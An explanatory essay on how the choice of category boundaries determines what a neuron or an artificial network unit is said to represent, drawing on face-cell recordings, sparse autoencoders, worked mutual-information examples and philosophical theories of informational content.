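# How category boundaries determine what a neuron or network unit represents

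## Units, responses and the question of what they represent

Neuroscientists explain parts of the brain by stating what each part represents, and computer scientists do the same for artificial neural networks. They might say that one neuron in a monkey represents faces, or that one unit in a language model represents French text. Each such claim draws a boundary around a category, but the same measurements often fit several boundaries.

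A cell in a monkey's visual cortex might fire strongly when the animal looks at a photograph of a face, weakly when something covers the mouth, and hardly at all when the photograph shows a chair. The obvious description is that the cell represents faces. "Whole upright faces" also fits, and it explains the weak response, since a face without a visible mouth falls partly outside that category. So does "a certain combination of curves and dark patches", which faces have and chairs mostly lack. All three descriptions fit these photographs, but they predict different responses to others, such as an upside-down face or the front of a car.

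The cell simplifies real recordings. For *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from face-selective regions in two macaques. They scored each site by the difference between its responses to faces and to other images, divided by the sum of the two. In one region the average score was 0.63 in the first monkey and 0.64 in the second, which means the response to faces was more than four times the response to other images. When an object in the scene hid the face, the sites still responded to the place where the face should have been, about 30 to 40 milliseconds later than to a visible face.

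Other recordings support the rival descriptions. The review *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* lists sensitivity to combinations of parts in the correct spatial arrangement as a property of face cells, which favours "whole faces". In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, however, a single part of the face, often the mouth or the eyes, dominated the responses of most neurons, and combinations of parts explained very little. Covering the mouth should therefore greatly change the response of one cell but barely affect that of its neighbour.

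### How a unit gets its label

A *unit* is a single neuron in a brain or a single element of an artificial network. Its *activation* is its activity on a given input, which is a firing rate for a neuron and a single computed number for an artificial element. *Activation* can also mean the activity of a whole layer, which is a list with one number for each unit. The *stimulus set* is the set of inputs researchers test the unit on.

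To label a unit, researchers show it the stimulus set, rank the inputs by the activation each produces, and name what the top-ranked inputs have in common. With a language model the inputs are passages of text, and software often does the naming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks work internally), describes automated pipelines that collect the inputs with the highest activations and infer a concept from them.

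A label can only reflect contrasts that the stimulus set contains. If every face in the set is upright, no ranking will separate "faces" from "upright faces". The label also depends on which images are compared in the scoring. For *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, researchers showed 700 photographs to five macaques and computed a *d′* for each recording site, which is the difference between its average responses to two groups of images, relative to the spread of those responses. One group contained images with prominent faces, and the other contained images with neither faces nor animals. The average *d′* ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 in the four macaques with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and was 0.15 in the fifth, which had electrodes in the primary visual cortex. Excluding animals from the second group was sensible,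 since an animal may have a face, but it meant that a picture of an animal with no prominent face was in neither group. The score therefore measures how well the sites separate faces from, say, food, but not how they respond to the doubtful cases in between.

Such a decision sets a *category boundary*, the line that determines which inputs count as the same kind. Researchers also draw boundaries between activity levels, when they decide how strong a response must be to count as firing, and between units, when they decide which cells count as face cells.

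Researchers found the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a patient with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in the brain. The cell responded to different pictures of the actress, but *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did not respond when she was pictured next to Brad Pitt, and that it did respond to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston. The label "Jennifer Aniston" therefore covers pictures that the cell did not respond to and leaves out one that it did, and no ordinary word matches the cell's responses exactly.

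### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The phrase "face cell" conflates the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers because it splits one vague question into two clear ones. The first is whether a language model's vehicles are single neurons or patterns spread over many. The second is whether the model represents causal facts about the world or only the way words are distributed in text. In the opening example, the vehicle is known to be the cell, and the three descriptions differ in the content they assign to it.

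It is hard to say what makes one content the right one. Williams and colleagues ask why a given state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Dogs are easy to rule out if the state does not respond to them, but cat-shaped things are much harder to rule out because nearly every cat is cat-shaped.

Researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it for a vehicle, an element inside a second network that researchers use to analyse a language model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input, and calls whatever encodes that pattern a "feature vector". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature purely geometrically and treat whether it means anything to a person as a separate empirical question. The sentence "the model has a face feature" could therefore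 mean only that someone has located a vehicle, or also that they have established that its content is faces. From here on, *feature* means a content, specifically a property of the input that a network is said to represent.

### Activation space, directions and sparse autoencoders

In artificial networks the vehicle may be a pattern of activation over many units, and such patterns are usually described geometrically. If a layer has only two units, the activation of the first can be plotted on a horizontal axis and that of the second on a vertical axis. An input that produces activations of 3 and 1 is plotted at (3, 1), and every input corresponds to a point in the same way. This plane is the layer's *activation space*. A layer of 4,000 units has 4,000 axes, which can't be drawn, but the same arithmetic applies.

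A *direction* is an arrow from the origin of this space. We find how far a point lies along an arrow of length one by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is the point's reading along that arrow. For example, the point (3, 1) has a reading of about 2.8 along the diagonal arrow (0.71, 0.71). An arrow is a *feature direction* if the network carries a feature along it, so that the reading tracks how strongly the feature is present.

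A *basis* is a set of directions that can together describe every point. The two unit axes form one basis. The diagonal and the arrow at right angles to it, (−0.71, 0.71), form another, in which the same point has readings of 2.8 and −1.4. Both bases describe the point completely. A basis made up of feature directions is called a *feature basis*, and it may have more directions than the layer has dimensions.

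Suppose the network carries "is written in French" along the diagonal and "mentions a dog" along the arrow at right angles to it. The second unit then rises by the same amount for a French text and for a text about a dog. This makes it a *polysemantic unit*, one that responds to several apparently unrelated features. The information is still intact, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that mixed responses can result from the choice of coordinates alone.

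In some layers, the unit axes form a *privileged basis*, a set of directions that the network's structure or training singles out. Barez and colleagues contrast two places in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the hidden layer of its MLP blocks, a function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each unit separately, so the unit axes are privileged. In the residual stream, the running total that successive parts of the network read and add to, no operation favours the unit axes, so researchers have less reason to expect a single unit to have a clear label.

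In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the feature is recovered exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the layer's activation is the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that its use in large language models is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic units can also appear in networks that have enough units for all their features.

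A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for working back from activations to candidate feature directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*. A layer of 4,000 units might get a list of 32,000 numbers, each of them the value of one *latent*, an element of the autoencoder's dictionary. Its decoder *D* then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum: each latent has a fixed direction, and its value sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

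$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the absolute values of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The result describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Designers usually fix every decoder direction at length one, because training could otherwise lower the second term by shrinking all the values and lengthening the directions to match, without making the latents sparser. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values.

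This objective does not refer to meaning, so the latents have no names at first. Researchers name them much as they name neurons, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good description predicts when a latent will be active on new text but does not establish what the latent does inside the model. The training yields a sparse basis that reconstructs the activations, and whether that basis is unique depends on further assumptions.

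### From grandmother cells to directions

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing entered neuroscience twice, once as a joke. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the joke to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in caricature or upside down. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, and moves on to grandmother cells. A *grandmother cell* now means a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. After the operation, Portnoy can still conceive of mothers in general but not of his own. Lettvin was mocking the belief that ideas are stored in particular cells, but his story also raises the boundary problem, because the recordings suggest that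 the cells represent any mother, while the operation suggests that they represent only Portnoy's.

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had made the serious version of the proposal in 1967, when he predicted *gnostic neurons*, single cells for complex stimuli such as faces, hands and emotional expressions. He held that a redundant set of these cells represents each category. By the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues had reported cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation. Most face cells fail the strict test, however, because even the most selective usually respond, though more weakly, to a variety of individual faces. Gross therefore favoured ensemble coding, in which each cell responds to something slightly different and only the pattern across many cells is unique to one grandmother.

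Research on artificial networks later took a similar course. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of text-processing networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. Too many other neurons were polysemantic, so researchers shifted their attention from single neurons to directions. By mid-2024, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract directions from models with billions of parameters.

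The move from single cells to directions did not settle what is represented. A direction with a high value for every photograph of a face may represent faces, whole upright faces or a collection of shapes, just as a cell may. There are three main answers to which boundary is right. The first is that no boundary is right apart from an observer's purposes, so a unit represents faces for one inquiry and face-like shapes for another. The second is that the rest of the system fixes the boundary by how it uses the unit's activity. The third is that the network has a true set of features, which researchers can in principle recover, and the right boundary is that of the corresponding feature in the set.

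## How moving a boundary changes the content

Moving the boundary of a category such as "face" can change how likely a face is once a unit has fired, and how much the firing has changed that likelihood. People who disagree about which boundary is right can still agree on how these probabilities change. Several philosophers define content in terms of such probabilities, so under their definitions moving the boundary can also change the content.

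Moving a boundary between activity levels can change the description of a cell, just as moving a boundary between inputs can, such as from "face" to "whole face". Imagine a cell that fires 40 spikes a second for whole faces, 15 for partial faces, such as those with the mouth covered, and 3 for everything else. If a researcher treats any rate above 10 as a signal, every face produces the signal and nothing else does, so "face" describes the signal exactly. If the researcher raises the cutoff to 25, only whole faces produce the signal, so "whole face" becomes the exact description, even though the cell's responses haven't changed.

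A single firing happens only once, so a researcher who wants to know how often such firings accompany faces has to count other firings too. The boundaries between units matter because the answer can depend on whether those other firings come from the same cell, from all the cells that prefer whole faces, or from every face cell in the region.

### One unit in two worlds

In an invented example, a unit fires with probability 0.9 when the input is a whole face, 0.3 when it is a partial face and 0.05 when it is anything else. In World A, whole faces make up 10% of inputs, partial faces 10% and other things 80%. In World B, where people often cover their mouths, whole faces make up 5%, partial faces 40% and other things 55%. The table shows the expected number of firings from 10,000 inputs in each world.

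| Input | World A: inputs | World A: firings | World B: inputs | World B: firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole faces | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 450 |
| Partial faces | 1,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Other things | 8,000 | 400 | 5,500 | 275 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 1,925 |

In World A, 900 of the unit's 1,600 firings come from whole faces, so the probability of a whole face given a firing is 0.56. Another 300 come from partial faces, so the probability of any face, whole or partial, is 0.75. "Face" can never score lower than "whole face" on this measure, because every whole face is also a face.

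The comparison changes if we account for how common each category is. Only 10% of inputs in World A are whole faces, so the firing makes a whole face 5.6 times as likely as before. Faces of either sort make up 20% of inputs, and the firing makes them 3.75 times as likely, so "whole face" now has the higher score.

Both of these measures consider only the moments when the unit fires. *Mutual information* counts its silences too. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let *F* be whether the unit fires and *C* whether the input belongs to the category. Their mutual information is

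$$I(F;C)=\sum_{f,c} p(f,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,c)}{p(f)\,p(c)} .$$

Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if firing were independent of the category. For "whole face" in World A, the unit fires to a whole face on 9% of inputs, compared with 1.6% expected by chance, which contributes 0.224 bits. It fires to something else on 7% of inputs (−0.073 bits), stays silent to a whole face on 1% (−0.031) and stays silent to something else on 83% (0.112). Before rounding, the four terms add up to 0.233 bits.

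The same calculation for "face" gives 0.211 bits, so in World A the unit carries more information about whole faces than about faces in general. In World B the order reverses, with 0.092 bits for "whole face" and 0.123 for "face". Whole faces are so rare there that 1,475 of the 1,925 firings come from something else, mostly partial faces. The unit responds to each kind of input exactly as it did in World A.

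A three-way division of the inputs into whole faces, partial faces and other things is finer than either "whole face or not" or "face or not". In World A, it carries 0.270 bits of information about firing. This is 0.059 bits more than "face or not", because faces make up a fifth of all inputs, and learning whether a face is whole reduces the uncertainty about firing by 0.296 bits on average. Subdividing a category never reduces the information, and it adds none if the unit responds equally to both parts.

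One could split whole faces further into frontal and profile views, then into individual people, then into single photographs. Mutual information stops increasing only when the unit responds with the same probability to every input within each category. That division only sorts the inputs by the unit's own responses, and it may have no category that corresponds to "face". Anyone who wants to stop earlier has to set a penalty for extra categories, which mutual information does not include.

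The cell with three firing rates illustrates the same point for activity levels. If it always fires at the same rate for a given input, and the inputs are those of World A, its exact rate carries 0.922 bits about the three-way division. A cut at 10 spikes a second preserves 0.722 bits and a cut at 25 preserves 0.469, so if information is the only criterion, it is best not to divide the rates at all.

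Grouping units differently can also reverse the order. Suppose a brain region in World A contains equal numbers of two kinds of cell. Half behave like the unit in the example, and the other half fire with probability 0.9 to both whole and partial faces and 0.05 to other things. A researcher who groups the unit only with cells like itself gets the figures above. A researcher who groups all the cells as "face cells" gets a type whose average firing probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. Given a firing from this broader type, the probability of a whole face falls from 0.56 to 0.47, and the probability of a face rises from 0.75 to 0.79. Mutual information is now higher for "face" (0.310 bits) than for "whole face" (0.202 bits). The same firing belongs to both types, but the narrower type carries more information about whole faces than about faces.

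### Rules for turning probabilities into content

To derive a content from these figures, a theory needs a rule that selects one category. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* shaped the later debate, proposed a very strict one. Stegmann writes in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* that, for Dretske, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of fire, given the smoke, is one. By that standard, the unit in the example carries no information about faces, because other things sometimes make it fire. Critics objected that real signs almost never make anything certain, and later philosophers looked for weaker rules.

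Roche and Sober set out the basic options in *Disjunction and Distality*. Under one rule, the content is whatever is most probable given the firing, which is "face" in both worlds. Under another, it is whatever has its probability raised by the greatest factor by the firing, which is "whole face" in both. Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher have defended theories of this second type. If the increase is measured as a difference instead, the content is again "face", whose probability rises by 0.55 in World A, compared with 0.46 for "whole face".

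Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, proposes a rule he calls *maxMI*, which says that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. He argues that neuroscientists already follow this rule implicitly when they work out what a cell represents. If "face" and "whole face" are the only candidates, maxMI gives "whole face" in World A and "face" in World B. The table gives the scores for each measure and for ordinary statistical correlation, which Roche and Sober also consider. The higher score in each pair is in bold.

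| Measure | World A: whole face | World A: face | World B: whole face | World B: face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given firing | 0.56 | **0.75** | 0.23 | **0.86** |
| Factor by which firing raises the probability | **5.6** | 3.75 | **4.7** | 1.9 |
| Amount by which firing raises the probability | 0.46 | **0.55** | 0.18 | **0.41** |
| Correlation with firing | **0.67** | 0.60 | **0.41** | 0.40 |
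| Mutual information in bits | **0.233** | 0.211 | 0.092 | **0.123** |

The highest-probability rule tends to select broad categories. "Visible object" would beat "face" if both were candidates. The greatest-factor rule tends to select narrower categories, because a category's factor is the unit's firing probability for that category divided by its overall firing probability, so the category that drives the unit most reliably has the greatest factor. If the unit fired with probability 0.95 to well-lit whole faces, "well-lit whole face" would beat "whole face". The results of both rules therefore depend heavily on the list of candidates. Robert Rupert, who defends a rule based on the most reliable trigger, shortens the list by admitting only natural kinds, such as animal species.

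Experiments on animal learning suggest that animals respond to how much a cue raises the probability of an event, rather than to the probability itself. Stegmann describes work by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When 40% of tones came with a shock and shocks never occurred otherwise, the rats formed the strongest possible association. At 20%, the association was almost as strong. When the chance of a shock was 20% both with and without the tone, the rats learned hardly anything, although the tone coincided with shocks just as often as before. This evidence about learning in rats doesn't establish that a cell's content follows the same rule.

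maxMI needs a list of candidates too, since the three-way division would beat both "face" and "whole face". Heemskerk limits the options with considerations from outside information theory. The internal variable may take only values that later parts of the system can use, which constrains where the cuts between activity levels fall. The external variable may take only values that the senses can tell apart. The candidates must also be relevant to what the system containing the representation does, such as recognising faces. His theory is therefore not purely statistical, because function selects the candidates and information ranks them. But "face" and "whole face" could both plausibly make the list for face recognition, and then the mix of inputs would decide between them.

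Pohl et al. (2026) use information theory for a more modest purpose, which is to help researchers combine results from different studies. They express four aspects of representation that neuroscientists study (sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality) as separate informational quantities, and use research on the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, as a case study. They present the framework as a conceptual tool, not a new approach.

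Some philosophers think content should not depend on how common each input is. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss predators that avoid both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like bees. Suppose either insect triggers a certain brain state in the predator with probability 0.6, and droneflies outnumber bees by six to four. When the state occurs, the insect is more likely to be a dronefly than a bee. But if the state represents droneflies, it is hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on theories that make content depend on how common each input is, killing some of the bees could change what the state represents.

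Their complaint is strongest against rules whose scores depend on how common each candidate is, such as the highest-probability rule and maxMI. The greatest-factor rule gives a tie, 0.6 to 0.6, however many bees there are. But Artiga and Sebastián point out a different weakness in that rule, which is that bees could evolve to look less like typical bees, and droneflies would then trigger the state more reliably than bees do. One reply is that the state represents "bee-looking thing" rather than either insect. They grant that this may be plausible for simple predators, but argue that it is not for human beings, who can think about bees and not just about how bees look.

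Usher's theory adds a condition that makes what a unit represents depend on where the boundary between units is drawn. A state represents dogs only if dogs raise its probability more than anything else does and it raises the probability of a dog more than any other state does. This sensibly prevents a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs. Artiga and Sebastián object that it also prevents two states from representing the same thing. If one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track a moving object, only the better predictor represents its path. Similarly, only the single best face cell would represent faces if each cell counts separately, but a whole group could if it counts as one type.

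### The disjunction problem

Moving a boundary also changes which firings are errors. If the unit in World B represents faces, 14% of its firings are errors. If it represents whole faces, 77% are. If it represents "whole face, partial face or anything else that makes it fire", none are.

The *disjunction problem* is the difficulty of explaining why a state represents one thing, A, rather than the disjunction "A or B", where B is anything else that also triggers the state. Jerry Fodor argued in 1984 that simple causal theories face this problem because a state correlates better with "A or B" than with A alone. A theory that always favours the broader category can't account for misrepresentation, which clearly happens sometimes. Roche and Sober reply that Fodor's claim follows only if "correlates" refers to the probability of the cause given the state. On the usual statistical measure of correlation,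 a state can correlate better with the narrower category, as it does with "whole face" in both worlds.

A rule that always favours the shorter list would be wrong too. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of metamers, colours that differ in their mixture of wavelengths but produce the same response in the eye. Intuitively, a brain state that responds to two metamers represents either one. Under a rule that allows only the best candidate, it would represent only the metamer that had a slight statistical edge.

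Roche and Sober's test for the disjunction problem is deliberately lenient. They consider two causes, X and Y, that never occur together but that each sometimes accompany the state. A theory passes if, for at least one set of probabilities, it makes the content X rather than Y or "X or Y". In one of their cases, the state raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers that of "X or Y" from 0.824 to 0.608, so any rule that assigns content based on an increase in probability gives X.

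The rule that measures the increase in probability as a difference passes this test but still selects the broader category, "face", in World A. There, the firing raises the probability of a whole face by 0.46 and of a partial face by 0.09. Since the two cannot occur together, it raises the probability of a face by the sum, 0.55. This rule ranks a category above either of its two parts whenever a firing raises the probability of both.

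### Near and distant causes

The content can also shift along the chain of causes that makes the unit fire. A face reflects light, the light stimulates the retina, and earlier parts of the brain then stimulate the unit. The *distality problem* is to explain why the unit represents the face rather than a later cause in the chain, such as the light.

In the causal chain from a face to the unit, however, links nearer the unit usually have a tighter statistical connection to it. Roche and Sober assume that each link raises the probability of the later ones, and that the nearest link "screens off" the face, meaning that once we know whether that link is active, knowing whether a face is present doesn't change the probability that the unit fires. The probability of firing to a face is then a weighted average of the high probability of firing when the link is active and the lower probability when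 it is not. This average must be below the higher probability unless faces always activate the link. A rule that selects the most reliable trigger will therefore select the link over the face.

Mutual information has the same bias, because each step along the chain can lose information about the face but cannot add any. If the unit in World A fired exactly when a certain pattern occurred in the previous layer, it would carry 0.634 bits about the pattern, compared with 0.233 bits about whole faces.

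Artiga and Sebastián apply this objection to the fusiform face area. Suppose a network there fires selectively to faces. Some structures in the thalamus, a relay station for signals from the eyes, will also be active whenever a face is in view, and the network will normally depend more closely on them than on faces. Eliasmith's and Usher's rules would then imply that the network represents activity in the thalamus. Even if a theory could exclude brain states from the candidates, Artiga and Sebastián think "face-looking thing" would probably still be a better candidate than "face".

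The highest-probability rule can sometimes select the intended object over nearer and more distant causes. In a numerical case that Roche and Sober construct, the probability of the intended object given the state is 0.676, compared with 0.632 for the nearer link and 0.637 for a more distant cause. The object has the highest probability partly because it is more common than the nearer link. But the same rule fails the disjunction problem, because "X or Y" is always more probable than X.

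Roche and Sober prove that this conflict is general. They examine eight basic theories, two of which turn out to be equivalent, and 240 hybrids that join two or more of them with "and" or "or". Some solve the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none solves both. A theory needs only one favourable set of probabilities to pass each test, so failure is serious.

They also try a two-step rule based on mutual information. It first finds the division of the inputs that carries the most information, then selects the member of that division whose probability the firing raises by the greatest factor. This rule solves the disjunction problem, but their version compares a three-way division with a two-way division that it subdivides, and the finer division never carries less information. In the example, the rule gives "whole face" in both worlds, but it would give something narrower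 if finer divisions were candidates. It also does not solve the distality problem.

One rule does pass both tests. It squares each probability before subtracting the earlier from the later. Roche and Sober don't recommend it, because they see no reason to square the probabilities rather than, say, cube them. It also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem in which both causes make the state more likely. In World A, whole and partial faces both make the unit more likely to fire, and the squaring rule gives the unit's content as "face".

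These results apply only to theories that use only probabilities and causes. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding a notion of function, so that a state could have the function of representing a distant object even if it correlates better with something nearer. They admit that it would then be unclear how large a role information would still play. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who combines information with function, has a related reason for rejecting mutual information, which the neuroscientist Randy Gallistel urged him to adopt. According to Heemskerk, Shea wants content to explain why an animal's behaviour succeeded and persisted, and the item with the most mutual information may be too near the senses to explain that.

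### Which cases to count

The example takes the shares of whole and partial faces as given, but for a real unit, someone has to decide which inputs to count. Worlds A and B could be two parts of one monkey's life, A in the colony and B with keepers who wear masks. maxMI gives "whole face" for A and "face" for B. If the monkey divides its time equally, the combined figures are almost tied, at 0.153 bits for "whole face" and 0.157 for "face". The same choice arises for a language model, because its training text may contain a different share of French than the text its users send.

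This is a case of the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group of cases from which a probability is taken. One event belongs to many such groups, and Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that its probability can change with how it is classified. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of it also affect rival accounts, including those that define probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency.

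Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual probability. A researcher with millions of texts could therefore predict a unit's responses well across many classes of text and still not know which class fixes the content of a particular firing.

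Ruth Millikan responded by restricting the counting to a local domain. In her theory, as Stegmann presents it, a sign carries information if its correlation with something in that domain is not accidental and is strong enough to have influenced how animals use the sign, through evolution or learning. The domain would then depend partly on the monkey's own history. Stegmann points out that, if so, the information depends on its users, and only the correlations exist independently of them. Millikan later abandoned the idea that natural information is an objective commodity, partly because of the reference class problem. She now treats it as an *affordance*, something the environment offers to a particular kind of animal.

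Shea's definition is less demanding. Under it, a state carries the information that a condition holds if, for a common natural reason within some domain, the condition is more likely when the state occurs than when it does not. In both worlds, the firing carries the information that there is a face, because a face is more likely given the firing, and the size of the increase doesn't matter. For the same reason, the firing also carries the information that there is a whole face and that there is a partial face. The definition doesn't determine which of these the firing represents, so Shea uses function to decide.

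The choice of reference class can even affect whether a firing raises or lowers a probability. In a recording session that shows only faces, half of them whole and half partial, a firing lowers the probability of a partial face from 0.5 to 0.25. The probability of a face stays at 1, so the firing carries no information that there is a face. Shea takes the chances to be objective rather than just frequencies, but that may not help him, since Hájek's argument also covers accounts based on physical tendencies.

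Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini also define information in terms of raised probability, but they allow accidental correlations. They add that the connection should be reliable, which Stegmann takes to mean that it should hold across a range of possible circumstances. In his example, footprints on a forest floor raise the probability of quails by 94%, but would raise it by only 54% if pheasants with identical feet lived there too. Applying the reliability condition still requires someone to decide whether the range includes a forest with pheasants.

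The three theories differ most over firings that occur without the thing they usually accompany, such as the 400 firings to other things in World A. Shea accepts that each of these firings belongs to a type that carries the information that there is a face, which seems to make the information false. Stegmann cites Kraemer's 2013 objection that natural information cannot be false. Millikan shares this assumption, as do Scarantino and Piccinini. Philosophers also commonly distinguish information from representation by saying that only representations can be wrong, so Shea would need another way to distinguish the two.

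Millikan avoids false information by denying that the 400 firings carry information about faces, because faces did not cause them in the usual way. Stegmann replies that these firings belong to the same type as the others. If belonging to a correlated type is enough to carry information, they should carry it too. If it isn't enough, whether a firing carries information depends on something other than correlation.

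Scarantino and Piccinini can say that every firing carries only the information that there is probably a face, which remains true when no face is present. Stegmann finds this the most effective way to deal with firings that occur without a face, but it puts the probability into the content. A firing would mean "a face, with probability 0.75" in World A and "a face, with probability 0.86" in World B, so the choice of reference class would still affect what it means.

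Scientists sometimes attribute information to an event without a frequency to base it on. A rat that falls ill after eating a food once will avoid that food, and researchers describe such single pairings in terms of information. Stegmann argues that the food's physical tendency to cause illness cannot replace the missing frequency, because rats also learn to avoid a food that had no such tendency when X-rays caused the illness.

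Stegmann also doubts that probability alone explains how scientists choose among the many things a signal makes more likely. Vervet monkeys give a distinct alarm call when an eagle approaches. The call raises the probability of an eagle, but also of a feathered animal, of an object with two eyes, and of other monkeys running into the bushes. Researchers describe the call as carrying only the information that an aerial predator is approaching, because they equate the call's information with what they think it brings to a listening monkey's mind.

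## The view that content is relative to the observer's categories

On the view that content is relative to the observer, researchers always choose what a signal is about, as when they connect a vervet's alarm call with an eagle. How often a unit fires in response to each photograph is a fact about the unit, but people bring the categories "face" and "whole face" to the photographs, and whether either category is right depends on the purpose someone has for it.

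Two bodies of work support this view, though neither states it in this exact form. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Romain Brette (2018) doubts that neurons encode properties of the world at all. Williams and colleagues accept that networks contain representations but deny that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts.

### A code that holds only in the experiment

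Neuroscientists often say that a neuron *encodes* a property, such as the tilt of a bar, when its firing varies with that property in an experiment. Brette objects that the code depends on details of the experiment, such as how bright the bar was and what else was on the screen. The experimenter knows these details, but nobody could work them out from the spike count.

A hypothetical neuron fires 40 spikes to a vertical bar, 20 to a tilted one and 5 to a horizontal one when the bar contrasts strongly with its background. When the bar is faint, it fires 20, 10 and 2. A researcher who uses only high-contrast bars will find that 20 spikes means "tilted", and one who uses only faint bars will find that it means "vertical". Both have measured correctly, but an animal outside the laboratory sees both kinds of bar, so there 20 spikes could mean either orientation.

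The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev put the point in symbols in *The Bayesian brain*, one of the 27 commentaries on the article. Experimenters usually describe a neuron by *P*(*r* | *S*), the probability of a response *r* given a stimulus *S*. Rahnev argues that *P*(*r* | *S*, Θ) is a better description, where Θ is a set of other variables that affect firing. For a tilted bar, these include the bar's colour and size, the background colour, the illumination, the contrast, and the animal's attention, arousal and metabolic state. Dozens of such variables can vary at once in any real situation.

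Averaging over the other variables connects the two descriptions:

$$P(r\mid S)=\sum_{\theta}P(r\mid S,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid S).$$

Each θ is one combination of values for the other variables, and *P*(θ | *S*) is how often that combination occurs with the stimulus. That frequency depends on the surroundings and the state of the animal, so an experimenter cannot learn it by measuring the neuron's response to each combination. If the experimenter holds everything but the tilt constant, one combination has a probability of one and the sum has only one term. Outside such experiments, a brain would have to take every combination into account to infer the stimulus from the response. Rahnev thinks that real brains could not do this for many of the responses that theorists assume.

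If the three positions of the bar are equally common, the imaginary neuron's spike count carries 1.58 bits about position in a session with only sharp bars, because the count always identifies the position. If half the bars are faint, a third of all presentations produce 20 spikes, a count that fits two positions, so the information falls to 1.25 bits. Brette warns in the *Neural coding* section of his blog that researchers greatly overestimate the information in neural activity when they forget that only an outside observer can see both the stimulus and the response.

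As Rahnev points out, a brain produces spikes continuously, so someone also has to decide where the response to a given stimulus starts and stops. Many sensory neurons *adapt*, firing less the longer a stimulus stays the same, which some researchers describe as a way of transmitting more information. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) replies that this is true only for a reader who knows how the code has changed, and that so far only the experimenter is known to have this knowledge.

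An obvious objection to this argument is that other neurons supply the information one neuron lacks. If a second neuron's count depended only on contrast, the two counts together would identify the position of the bar every time. Lehky and Sereno proposed in their commentary that theorists look at the responses of whole populations and the relations between those responses. Brette replies that a list of numbers has no more structure than a single number, and that it is the observer who notices the relations. This may be a fair objection to the idea that a population reads its own code, but it doesn't address the problem of missing context, which a population can clearly reduce. Some dependence on context would remain, since arousal and attention may alter the responses of the whole population.

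### Who receives the information?

Other commentators thought information theory already resolved the issue. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, a signal is a selection from a set of possibilities, and how much information it conveys depends on what else the receiver could have received. Randy Gallistel, who defended neural codes in his commentary, had stressed this in a 2009 book with King. In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, Rathkopf quotes their statement that the information in a signal depends on the receiver's prior knowledge of the possibilities and their probabilities. De-Wit and colleagues conceded that neuroscientists too often study what an experimenter can decode from neural activity, and urged them to ask what the brain could decode. On this account, a context-dependent code is not a problem as long as the receiver has the context.

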